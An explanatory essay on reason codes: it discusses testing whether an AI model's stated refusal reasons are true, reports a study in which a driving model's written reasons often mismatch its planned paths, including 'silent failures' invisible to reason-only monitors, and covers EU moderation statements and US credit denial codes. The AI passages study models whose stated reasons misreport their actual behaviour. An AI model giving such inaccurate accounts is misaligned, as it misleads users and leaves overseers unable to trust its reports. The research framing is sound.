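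A direct experiment on refusal codes could combine these methods. The tester would give the model a known reason to refuse, such as an operator's ban on scripts, and remove the ban to confirm that it caused the refusal. The model would then report its reason in three formats: a list that includes "operator rule", the same list without it, and the shorter list plus "other". If the model chose "operator rule" from the full list but "cyber" from the shorter one, the shorter list would have caused the false report. If it chose "cyber" even from the full list, the false report would have another cause.

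### Reasons for driving and other actions

When a system gives a reason for an action, an observer can also check whether it did what it said. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA driving model that takes in camera video and produces a short written reason and a planned path for the next few seconds. They ran it three times on each of 100 recorded scenes.

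The overall fidelity score was 42.5%, the average of two scores. The first measures how well the objects mentioned in the reason matched the objects around the car, and was 35.3%. The second measures how often the planned path matched the stated action, and was 49.6%. When the stated action was to stop, the path didn't end in a stop 37.9% of the time. The path matched stated steering actions much more often, and always matched when the action was keeping to the lane or edging around an obstacle.

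The mismatch on stopping is worrying, although the test for it is strict. A stop counted only if the car was almost stationary at the end of the planned path, so a car braking for a more distant red light could fail. The object score is harder to interpret. Mayumu and colleagues report missed pedestrians in a third of the scenes they checked, but they counted anyone within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side. A person walking away on the pavement behind the car may have had no bearing on the decision, in which case leaving them out of the reason would be correct.

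Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of the picture. In 14.3% of these runs, the path changed but the written reason did not. They call these silent failures, because anyone who monitored only the reasons would have missed the change. In 83.4% of runs both changed, which they class as faithful. That label is generous, because the model gave inconsistent reasons for 88 of the 100 scenes when only the random seed changed, so a new reason after blurring may have had nothing to do with the blur.

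The reasons don't come from a closed list. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the model, describes how the company labelled its training data. Labellers chose the driving decision from 15 fixed options, such as yielding or changing lanes, with at most one for speed and one for steering. Their instructions listed seven categories of cause, including traffic lights and nearby road users, but labellers could add others. They then combined the decision and its causes into a sentence.

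The labelling rules also required labellers to mark the cause "UNOBSERVED", with a brief justification, if nothing visible explained the driver's decision, so nobody had to invent a reason. Forced choice is therefore unlikely to explain the mismatches that Mayumu and colleagues found. Free text can also be wrong, and in this model a separate component turns the plan into an exact path, so the driving can differ from the text.

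Mayumu and colleagues used keywords to sort the written reasons into their own list of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of action. Any wording the keywords missed could have counted against the model.

The method used to classify stated decisions can change the result a great deal. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compares the decisions that language-model agents state with the actions they take. When a simple program inferred the stated decision from the last matching phrase in the agent's reasoning, the measured mismatch rate differed about tenfold from the rate obtained with an explicit decision tag. According to the study, the agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. A fixed code for the decision is useful because software can compare it directly with the action. Testing whether the agent's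 reason for that decision was the real one still requires changing the input.

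## Statements of reasons in content moderation

Outsiders can't rerun a social network's moderation system on an edited post, so they have to rely on the reasons the company reports. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a user's content must send that user a *statement of reasons*, and all but the smallest platforms must also send a copy to a public database.

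### What the Act requires

Article 17 of the Act, in the text from the Council of the European Union, sets out the duty to give users reasons. It applies when a service removes, hides or demotes content, cuts off payments, or suspends or closes an account because the user posted something that is illegal or only breaks the service's own terms. The duty doesn't cover deceptive bulk advertising, or users whose contact details the service lacks.

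The statement must describe the restriction, the facts the service relied on and any use of automation. It must also name the law or contract term, explain why the content violates it, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. The Act also requires the statement to be adequate in the sense used earlier, since the information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and enough for the user to appeal effectively.

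*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the Act gives no benchmark for how specific a statement of reasons must be, and the question remains open. In a complaint against TikTok, the German civil rights group GFF argues that a standard reply with only a general reference to the terms of service is inadequate. This is one side's reading of the law, but it fits the wording well.

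Article 24(5) requires platforms to submit their statements "without undue delay", with personal data removed, to a public database run by the European Commission. In September 2026, the overview page of the *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software alone had made 43% of the decisions. According to Brandes, the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements by 16 November.

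Platforms most often reported the category "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", followed by "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products" and "Consumer information infringements". The overview gives only this ranking, so it doesn't show what share of the statements fell under the catch-all category.

### How a decision becomes a database entry

Suppose an online marketplace's software removes a man's listing for a second-hand kitchen knife under a rule against long blades. The table shows how the marketplace could report the removal, using the main fields in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical description of what platforms submit.

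| Field | Form of the answer | Possible entry for the knife |
|---|---|---|
| Decision ground | one of two options, required | Content incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Contractual ground | free text, required for this decision ground | Weapons policy, section 2 |
| Explanation | free text, required for this decision ground | The blade is 20 cm long and the limit is 10 cm |
| Facts and circumstances | free text, required | A scan of new listings found the item |
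| Category | one of 16 options, required | Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products |
| Additional categories | from the same 16 options, optional | (blank) |
| Keywords | one or more from a longer list, optional | Prohibited or restricted products |
| Also illegal? | yes or no, optional | No |

Ranucci and colleagues count 17 categories, but the Commission's list has 16. Their extra category, "Not captured by any high-level category", isn't among the Commission's category values, although a similar phrase appears among the keywords.

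Fourteen of the 16 categories name a type of harmful or illegal content. Of the other two, one is a catch-all for terms violations, and the other is for notices in which the person complaining didn't specify the kind of illegal content. A platform that removes illegal content of a known kind outside the 14 therefore has to choose an inaccurate category.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database copy omits the user's options for redress, because those matter only to that user, and doesn't contain the moderated content. A researcher who reads the knife entry can't look at the listing to see how long the blade was, or tell whether the seller received a better explanation.

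### What the 99.8% figure measures

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements that platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. Platforms cited a violation of their terms of service in 99.8% of the statements and illegal content in the other 0.2%.

The 99.8% figure describes the decision ground, the field with two options, but Ranucci and colleagues cite it as the share of statements that used the catch-all category. In 2023 the catch-all was called "Scope of platform service", a name it kept until July 2025, according to the Commission's list of changes. The two fields are easy to confuse because both refer to the provider's terms. The knife entry has "incompatible with terms and conditions" as its ground but a specific category, so it would count towards the 99.8% without using the catch-all.

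The decision ground carries almost no information in this sample. When 99.8% of entries have the same value, learning the value removes only about 0.02 bits of uncertainty on average. Google Shopping alone submitted more than half of the sample.

Platforms have a reason to cite their own terms rather than the law, because laws differ between EU countries, while a contract can ban the same thing everywhere, including illegal content. When a post breaks both, the required field has room for only one ground. An optional "also illegal" field can record that the post broke the law too, but Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that only Snapchat, among the eight large networks they studied, used it systematically, marking 28.9% of cases as also illegal. LinkedIn and Pinterest said openly that when content breaks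 both the law and their policies, they report it under their terms. Such a report is true but leaves out the legal violation, so a reader would be wrong to infer from it that the content was legal.

### Two true descriptions of the same removal

The marketplace could also have filed the knife under "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", because that category includes the keyword "Goods/services not permitted to be offered on the platform". Ranucci and colleagues found several overlaps like this in the published schema. The "Other" category has a keyword for age-specific restrictions, although there is a separate category for protecting minors. It also covers nudity and adult sexual material, which they consider an overlap with "Cyber violence".

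The template for platforms' periodic transparency reports uses the same arrangement. In the copy that the wedding-planning site Hitched filled in, nudity, age restrictions and goods not permitted all come under the heading for content that violates the platform's terms.

Breaking any ban in a platform's terms also violates those terms, so Ranucci and colleagues conclude that the platform chooses between two true descriptions "with no rule of choice". The word "other" does not supply a rule, because some of the catch-all's keywords describe material that another category already covers.

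Neither entry for the knife would be false, but the overlap between categories would distort the statistics, as it does with the "cyber" and "hacking" codes in the worked example. Here, however, hundreds of companies share the list.

The catch-all is the accurate choice for some decisions. A marketplace may remove a listing because it is in the wrong language, or close an account because its owner isn't eligible to hold one, and neither reason has much to do with any of the 14 harms. The language case has a keyword, so a reader who saw the catch-all with that keyword would know exactly why the listing was removed. But keywords are optional, and an earlier audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023), found that platforms seldom used the optional fields to give detail.

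Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort passages from 447 policy documents, covering 31 services, into the categories. The model chose the catch-all most often, in 21.4% of 6,225 assignments. They argue that a classifier has no compliance costs to avoid, so this result suggests that the list itself is part of the reason the catch-all is used so often.

This part of the study is weak. One of the researchers, who has no formal legal training, labelled 75 passages to check the classifier. Only 29.8% of the classifier's labels matched hers, and it found 42.5% of the labels she had assigned. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.351, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the catch-all, only 12% of the classifier's labels matched. With a single annotator, it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the classifier, the annotator or the categories. The test also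 didn't reproduce the decision platforms make, because the classifier could give a passage several labels, while a platform has to choose one main category. The researchers acknowledge most of this and base their argument mainly on the overlaps in the schema, which anyone can check.

### What platforms write in their own words

A vague category would matter less if the free text beside it were specific. Whichever category the marketplace picks, it must name its rule and explain why the knife breaks that rule. But the schema doesn't prevent the marketplace from filling these fields with a stock sentence.

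In the 2023 data, platforms usually used stock sentences. Google Shopping filled the field for facts and circumstances with the same paragraph in 99.5% of its statements, listing the kinds of information it might consider in any decision. TikTok used the same sentence in 98.5% of its statements, saying only that it had acted after its own investigation. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences between them, one saying that content violated the terms of use and the other saying that an account did.

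The field for the contractual ground varied much more. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms of service in every case, so a reader who knew an entry came from Facebook learned nothing more from this field. Google Shopping's entries were far more useful. The ground in 37% of its terms-based statements was a promotional overlay on an image, which a seller can fix in minutes. A company could therefore be uninformative in one field and precise in another, so a study of only one field would misjudge it.

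Brandes looked at more recent statements and read all the free-text fields together. He put 396 platforms in a random order and took the first statement listed for each on 2 November 2026, until he had statements from 25 platforms. Because of a database error, two of the statements came from later in the month. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked its grades.

In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Fifteen of those restated the ground or category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but didn't identify what in the item had broken it.

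The remaining seven gave at least some feature of the item. One said that a photograph had a "Photo Quality Issue", and another that a listing contained pre-owned products. Under a stricter reading, which counts only a statement of fact about the particular item, six of these seven also fail, so only one of the 25 statements has an adequate explanation. That statement named two permissions and told the developer that a browser extension had requested them but didn't use them.

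The count is 18 or 24, depending on the coding rule. Brandes adopted the stricter reading after reading 13 of the statements, so he treats the original rule as primary. No one has independently repeated the coding. Even if the 25 platforms were a random sample, the share of platforms with an unexplained statement could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%. Because each platform supplied one statement, the result describes a range of companies, not the billions of entries, most of which come from a few very large companies. Still, Brandes had written down beforehand that he expected most statements to explain this point fully, and even the lenient count contradicted that expectation.

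In one statement in the sample, a platform told a host that he could offer short-term stays again once he had updated his registration details. The schema has no field for this information, which may help the person affected more than any improvement in the category would.

Other researchers have also found that the entries contain little information. Ranucci and colleagues cite a study by Groesch and others in which nearly half of the platforms supplied nothing meaningful beyond the required category. They also cite Eßer and Spanakis, who matched 100 TikTok statements with clauses in TikTok's terms and found that both were often very broad. Finding the right clause doesn't help a user much when the clause is that broad.

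### Entries and notices that give the wrong reason

Some entries give a legal ground that can't be right. Kaushal and colleagues found that when Facebook reported illegal content, it cited section 3.2 of its own terms as the legal ground, but a contract clause can't make content illegal. X gave "NsfwAdultContent" as the legal ground in 47% of its statements on illegal content, which looks like an internal label and isn't the name of any law. The posts may still have been illegal, but these entries don't identify which law applied.

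Brandes found a statement that listed five possible reasons. Its keyword indicated that the content wasn't in German, but another field listed the content's language as German. One date in a second statement was untrue, according to the statement itself. The team making the decision hadn't known when the content was posted, so they had entered the date of the decision to get the upload accepted. A third statement had the French word for "empty" in the required field for facts. The database accepted all three, as a check limited to form would. Brandes offers them as examples and doesn't estimate how common such statements are.

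The database holds only copies of the notices, so none of this proves that a user received a wrong reason. Cases in which somebody examined both the notice and the decision behind it provide better evidence. The Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described one in its 2021 decision on the "two buttons" meme. A Facebook user had posted a satirical version of the meme about the Turkish government and the Armenian genocide. One moderator judged that it broke the hate speech rule, and another that it broke the rule on cruel and insensitive content.

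Facebook removed the comment and told the user that it broke the rule on cruel and insensitive content. When the user appealed, Facebook upheld the removal under the hate speech rule without telling the user. The Board overturned the removal and recommended that Facebook make sure its notices name the rule it has enforced, and offer a new appeal if it later relies on a different rule.

The first notice may well have been accurate when Facebook sent it. It became false during the appeal, when the company switched to a different rule without updating the reason it had given. Anyone preparing a further challenge would have argued that the meme wasn't cruel, although Facebook was no longer relying on that reason. The case predates the Digital Services Act, and the user was in the United States. Article 20 of the Act now requires platforms to send a "reasoned decision" on each complaint, which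 should make it harder to defend changing the rule without telling the user.

### Whether the July 2025 changes helped

On 1 July 2025, the Commission introduced common templates for platforms' reports on their moderation totals and changed the database's categories to match. Some changes made the list more precise, such as the new category "Consumer information infringements", which was the third most reported by September 2026. Platforms use a new code when one suits them, but the ranking doesn't show whether they use it correctly.

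The catch-all probably also grew because the new list dropped the category for pornography or sexualised content. The keyword "Adult sexual material" now belongs to the catch-all, so a platform would most naturally file an ordinary pornographic post that breaks its terms there. This could affect many entries. In the 2023 data, adult content was the stated ground for 87.4% of Pinterest's terms-based statements, and Pinterest submitted 169 million statements in the second half of 2025. A rise in the catch-all after July 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that platforms had become lazier.

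Trujillo and colleagues (2026) were the first to examine reporting under the new templates. They compared 630 million statements that eight social networks submitted between July and December 2025 with the totals in the networks' own reports. They give no before-and-after figure for the catch-all category. They conclude that the structure of the data improved, but that platforms still interpret the same fields differently and many earlier problems remain.

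Their clearest evidence comes from comparing two counts that should match. The table shows how many times each network, on its own initiative, restricted content or accounts for breaking its terms.

| Network | Statements in the database (millions) | Actions in the network's own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
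| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

The database contains fewer than 1% of the decisions to restrict users' content that YouTube reports elsewhere. It contains none of those that X reports elsewhere, because X submits statements only about illegal content. Nearly all of X's entries also describe the content as synthetic media, and nearly all report a decision made without automation on the day of posting, which the researchers call implausible.

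A large gap between a company's reports and its statements in the database means that at least one of the two records is incomplete or that the company counts differently in each. Close agreement, as at Facebook, doesn't show that the reasons are true, because the same company wrote both records. Facebook's and Instagram's records do conflict on automation, since their reports describe extensive automated moderation but none of their statements in the database records a fully automated decision.

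### Poor design or unwilling platforms

Ranucci and colleagues suggest that the list of categories is partly responsible for vague reporting, and that stricter enforcement of the present list is unlikely to be enough. The overlap between categories supports this view. A marketplace that wanted to file the knife correctly couldn't tell from the schema which category to use. The broader category is also the safer choice for a company that fears a regulator will second-guess a specific label.

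The schema is harder to blame for missing explanations in the free text. It has a required field of up to 2,000 characters for explaining why the content broke the rule, but most platforms in Brandes's sample didn't use it for that. In 2023, AliExpress gave detailed explanations for about two-thirds of all the statements in the sample that concerned illegal content, while most other platforms gave none. Nobody could write 21 million explanations a day by hand, but software that removes a listing under a particular rule has usually recorded that rule and could copy it into the statement.

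Platforms must keep personal data out of the public copy, which is a good reason to use generic text there. It doesn't justify sending a generic notice to the user, who already knows what she posted. None of these studies compared a large set of notices with the matching database entries, so the amount of detail lost between the two is unknown.

A smaller field in the same schema shows both causes. Platforms must say what type of content they restricted, and the options include image, video, text and "other". More than three-quarters of the statements from Facebook and Instagram use "other", always with the label "account". The list has no option for accounts, so "other" is the right answer and the problem is the schema's design. Pinterest uses "other" for all its statements and labels 99.7% of them "Pin", even though a pin is normally an image or a video and the list has an option for each.

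## Reason codes for automated credit denials

American lenders also explain decisions with a standard list of reasons, but their rules explicitly cover cases where the real reason isn't on it. A lender that turns down an application for a loan or credit card must send the applicant an *adverse action notice*, which includes either the principal reasons or instructions for requesting them. Many lenders base the decision on a numerical score, and their software can work out the reasons from the same numbers.

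### What a lender has to disclose

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and from Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011. *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion on a bankers' forum, quotes the central provision, under which the reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Under the same provision, a lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that her score was too low.

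The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this part of the regulation, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with "age of automobile". There is no fixed number of reasons, though the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

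These rules strictly require lenders to give their actual reasons for a denial, but they require fairly little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time or how long would have been enough.

When a lender scores an application and then has a person review it, the reasons in a denial notice must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring but a loan officer rejects her, the notice must give the factors the officer relied on, even if the score also used some of them. If her score falls in a grey band, where it neither approves nor rejects her, and the officer rejects her after a review, the notice must give reasons from both stages.

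The commentary also bars lenders from using "application incomplete" as a default reason. A lender may give that reason only if it lacked the information to decide. If it had enough information and denied the applicant, it must give the reasons for that decision.

A denial notice can also list the factors behind the applicant's credit score, which are easy to confuse with the lender's own reasons. If the lender used a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The CFPB doesn't accept these factors as a substitute for the lender's reasons, because the lender may have denied the application for something else, such as the value of the collateral.

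### The sample form and its blank line

Regulation B includes sample notices that lenders may copy. The best known, form C-1 in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, has a checklist of 23 reasons, including "Length of employment", "No credit file" and "Bankruptcy". For four of the 23, the reason is only that the lender was unable to verify something. The last line is "Other, specify", followed by a blank.

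The appendix's introduction describes the forms as illustrations built around common factors, and tells lenders to add or substitute any reason they often use that isn't listed. A lender whose actual reasons aren't on the form "will not satisfy the notice requirement by simply checking the closest identifiable factor". It has to add the right reason to the form, or check "other" and explain.

In the appendix's example, a lender counts references only from banks and similar institutions. Its notice should give "insufficient bank references" as the reason, not "insufficient credit references". The broader phrase is nearly right, but it might lead an applicant to get a reference from a finance company, which this lender would ignore.

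This rule prohibits lenders from forcing a denial into a listed reason that doesn't fit, and the European moderation schema has no equally direct prohibition. A lender can still report inaccurate reasons if it treats the form's 23 lines as the only options.

### Working out the reasons from a score

A *scorecard* gives an applicant points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Suppose a scorecard uses three factors and has a pass mark of 105 out of 180. Credit utilisation is the share of the applicant's credit limits that she has borrowed, length of history is how long she has had credit, and cash-flow volatility is how much the money moving through her bank account varies from month to month.

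An applicant scores 20 of 60 points for utilisation, 30 of 50 for history and 10 of 70 for cash flow. Her total is 60, so the lender turns her down. One simple way to find the reasons is to subtract each score from its maximum and rank the differences:

shortfall = maximum points − applicant's points

Her shortfalls are 40, 20 and 60, so cash-flow volatility is the first reason, utilisation the second and length of history the third.

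The CFPB lets lenders choose a method but describes two that it accepts, both of which compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average instead of the maximum. One uses the average among applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the pass mark. The other uses the average among all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to those of either one. The table adds invented averages to the example.

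| Factor | Her points | Below the maximum | Below the average of those who just passed | Below the average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 20 | 40 | 22 | 25 |
| Length of history | 30 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Cash-flow volatility | 10 | 60 | 19 | 40 |

Cash flow ranks first in two of the columns, but utilisation ranks first when the applicant is compared with people who just passed. In this example, those people averaged only 29 points for cash flow, so her poor score on it set her apart from them less. Measuring from the maximum tends to rank factors higher when they have many points available, including some on which even successful applicants do badly.

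Two methods that the bureau accepts put different reasons first, even though all the arithmetic is exact. The difference matters little for this notice because it has room for both reasons. It would matter much more if the lender's software printed only one.

### A cause without a code

Suppose the lender's list has codes for utilisation and history but none for cash-flow volatility. The software skips volatility, and the notice lists utilisation first, although it was only the second-largest cause by shortfall from the maximum. Both reasons on the notice are real, but it omits the factor that accounts for half of the 120 points she lost. The commentary forbids lenders from leaving out a principal reason in this way.

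The omission also misleads her about how to get approved. If she pays off her cards and earns every available point for utilisation, her total rises to 100, and the lender turns her down again. Of the three factors, only cash flow, the one left out, could have changed the decision by itself. A full score for it would bring her total to 120 and get her the loan.

Form C-1 as printed has no accurate code even for utilisation. The nearest line is "Excessive obligations in relation to income", which compares debts with earnings, whereas utilisation compares debts with credit limits. A well-paid woman who has nearly reached a low limit on her only credit card could have high utilisation but little debt. For cash-flow volatility, a hurried lender might check "Temporary or irregular employment", which would be false for a shopkeeper who has run the same business for twenty years and earns most of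 her money in December.

The order can also change depending on how finely the list divides a factor. Suppose an applicant loses 40 points on utilisation and 60 on cash flow, which the scorecard splits into overdrafts (25), gaps between payments (18) and swings in the balance (17). Utilisation comes first if the software ranks the three cash-flow inputs separately, but cash flow comes first if it adds them together. A lender therefore has to decide which inputs belong under one code before it can say which reason was the largest.

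### Why complex models give more than one ranking

In a scorecard, each factor adds its own points regardless of the others, but in many machine-learning models, a factor's effect depends on the others. High card balances, for example, might hardly matter for someone with a steady income but count heavily against someone whose income varies. Neither factor then has a fixed number of points, so the lender needs an *attribution method*, a procedure for dividing a score among the inputs.

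*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, are a popular choice. The calculation starts from a reference applicant and changes her factors one at a time into the real applicant's, recording the points lost at each step. Since the loss can depend on the order of the changes, the method averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of factors changed before factor i, and v(S) is the number of points lost when the factors in S have the real applicant's values and the rest have the reference values.

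Suppose poor utilisation alone lowers an applicant's score by 15 points and poor cash flow alone lowers it by 5, but together they lower it by 70. A short history takes off 35 points regardless of the other two, so an applicant with all three loses 105. Utilisation accounts for 15 of those points if it changes before cash flow and 65 if it changes afterwards, an average of 40.

| Factor | Lost if only this factor is poor | Shapley value | Regained if she fixes only this factor |
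|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 15 | 40 | 65 |
| Length of history | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Cash-flow volatility | 5 | 30 | 55 |

Each column gives a different order, and none contains a mistake. The Shapley values conveniently add up to the 105 points she lost. But suppose she missed the pass mark by 50 points. Fixing her cash flow would get her the loan, and a longer history wouldn't. The Shapley ranking still puts history higher, so a notice with room for two reasons would omit cash flow.

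The choice of reference applicant also affects the result. For a plain scorecard, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's shortfall from the reference on that factor, so the bureau's two accepted methods amount to Shapley values with different reference groups. The two methods disagreed in the earlier example even though the factors did not interact.

Some versions of the method can assign points to a factor that the model does not use, because they fill in unknown factors with values that usually accompany the known ones. Suppose half of all applicants are freelancers, all freelancers and no other applicants have volatile cash flow, and the model deducts 60 points for volatility alone. The average applicant loses 30 points, so a freelancer loses 30 more than average. Because her cash flow can be inferred from her occupation, the method splits those 30 points and assigns 15 to each factor.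 A notice giving "type of occupation" as a reason would then break the rule that reasons relate only to factors the system scored.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods across six models and four real-world datasets, one of them about German borrowers. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and data scientists often resolved the conflicts with rules of thumb. This is good evidence that the choice of method matters in practice, though the study didn't examine actual notices from lenders.

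Regulation B allows lenders to use Shapley values, but its test of "substantially similar" results is hard to apply to a complex model. This is because the accepted methods compare average points for each factor, and a complex model may not assign points by factor.

### The bureau's two circulars

The CFPB addressed complex models in two pieces of guidance. In one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them accurately. Read strictly, this means that a lender that can't find out why its model rejects people shouldn't use that model to reject them.

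In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB wrote that lenders may not rely on the checklist if the listed reasons don't specifically and accurately reflect the principal reasons for the decision. It repeated the example of "insufficient bank references" and added others that fit newer kinds of data.

In one example, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession. A notice citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender believed that her profession mattered because of future earnings. The lender would be giving its theory of why her profession matters instead of naming her profession as the reason. Form C-3, another sample notice in the appendix, lists "Type of occupation" among its reasons, which would be much closer to the actual reason.

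The circular's other example is a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would be true but probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to disclose details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought. The bureau cited a 2008 Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that the card company CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit for using places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. A customer could act on or object to "payments at pawn shops" much more easily than "purchasing history".

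The bureau therefore objected to reasons that were too general as well as to false ones. It considered specific reasons especially important when a lender uses unexpected data, because the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor relates to repayment. An applicant would be unlikely to guess, for example, that her choice of shops had counted against her.

### What is still binding

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The notice lists Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03, although some legal summaries mention only the first. The CFPB now marks its web page for Circular 2023-03 as archived.

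The bureau gave general reasons for withdrawing the whole batch: it wanted guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It didn't say that either circular had misread the law. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and left open reissuing some of the guidance.

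The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars never bound lenders. Circular 2023-03 stated that it imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the bureau. The Act and the regulation require lenders to give specific and principal reasons, and Appendix C contains the ban on checking the closest reason, along with the bank references example. Lenders and applicants lost the bureau's view on professions and shopping habits, and its plain statement that complex algorithms get no exemption. A lawyer can still argue for both positions from the text, since neither the duty to give reasons nor the commentary makes an exception for algorithms.

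The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, amends Regulation B's sections on discouraging applicants, evaluating applications, special credit programmes and lenders' tests of their own compliance. It doesn't amend § 1002.9, which contains the notice rules, or Appendix C. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by a consumer law centre that strongly opposes the changes, also lists the adverse action rules as unchanged. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a copy checked on 24 August, still has the 23 reasons and the ban on choosing the nearest one.

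Civil rights and housing groups are challenging the April rule in court. NCLC describes one case in Washington, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announces another, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. The rule did not change the notice requirements, so lenders would still have to give accurate reasons whoever wins.

The rule may nevertheless make an accurate reason less useful to some applicants. Under the old text, a lender could be liable for using a neutral factor that disadvantaged a protected group much more than others and wasn't justified by business need. A notice naming the factor could help an applicant bring that complaint. The amended regulation allows a complaint about a neutral factor only if the lender meant it as a stand-in for a protected trait such as race.

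Enforcement is also weaker. According to the Federal Register notice, the bureau will enforce only where statute requires it, though state officials and other federal agencies can still act. In November 2026 the watchdog group Better Markets criticised one of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, saying its AI framework for banks ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

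Colorado is taking a different approach. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. The data wouldn't tell the applicant in the example which factor lowered her score the most, but she would see that the lender had looked at her cash flow, which a notice without that code wouldn't tell her.

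### What carries over to language models

The hospital administrator whose request for a script was refused with the code "cyber" has no legal right to a notice, because these rules cover only credit. Some of them would still suit an AI service. Lenders may not check the closest reason when none fits, and an AI service in that position should likewise add a code or use "other" and explain. The rule about stages also applies. If a safety classifier blocked the request, the explanation should come from the classifier's record, and the service shouldn't ask for one from a chat model that had no access to the decision. Lenders also may not cite only "our policies" as the reason for a denial, so a chatbot that does this falls short of the credit rules.

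The calculation behind credit reason codes is much harder to apply to a language model's refusals. A scorecard adds up points, so anyone with the points and the pass mark can check how much each factor contributed. A language model doesn't assign separate points to cyber harm, doubt about the user and an operator's rule when it declines a request. Testers can estimate which factors mattered by editing the request, but the model's own explanation is a weak substitute for such tests.

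A service that uses a safety classifier can report exactly which threshold a request crossed, which explains the block but not the score behind it. Dividing a neural network's score among the words of a request is at least as hard as dividing a complex credit model's score among its inputs.

A lender that let a language model approve or reject applicants would owe them the same specific reasons as any other lender. A safer design would have the model extract facts from bank statements and leave the decision to a scorecard. The lender could then compute the reasons exactly, although the model might still misread a document. If the model recorded a monthly income of $6,000 as $600, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would accurately state the scorecard's reason, but the applicant would need to see the $600 figure to find the mistake.

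## Designing categories, the "other" option and free text

Lenders use codes to explain rejections to applicants rather than writing each one a letter in their own words, and an AI service has good reasons to do the same.

### What fixed codes do well

Software can count codes, so an auditor can find out in seconds how many of last month's refusals concerned cyber harm. If two services use the same list and apply it the same way, the auditor can compare them. A company can have a lawyer check one sentence for each code, then have it translated into thirty languages, and know what every user will read. A program can act on a code, for example by choosing another model, without interpreting a paragraph.

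Survey researchers have long favoured closed questions, which offer fixed answers. Neuert, Meitinger and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Open-ended Questions in Surveys*, report that the share of open questions in scientific surveys has fallen significantly since the field began, mainly because they take more effort to answer and analyse. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, attributes the dominance of closed questions to the difficulty and expense of coding open answers. In his own experiment, he found that open answers do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns.

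Cost is still a fair argument for fixed categories. A service that refuses a million requests a day can't pay people to read a million explanations. It could have a language model sort them, but the model would need categories to sort them into, so the service would still need a fixed list and would also have the model's sorting errors.

### Survey answers with and without a list

A 1979 experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, which Salganik describes in *Wiki surveys*, shows how much a short list can miss. Respondents were asked what they would most prefer in a job. Some chose from five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Others answered in their own words, and nearly 60% of their answers fell outside the five options.

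The list had no "other" option, so someone who cared most about pleasant colleagues would have had to choose something else, and her answer would have looked as firm as anyone else's in the results.

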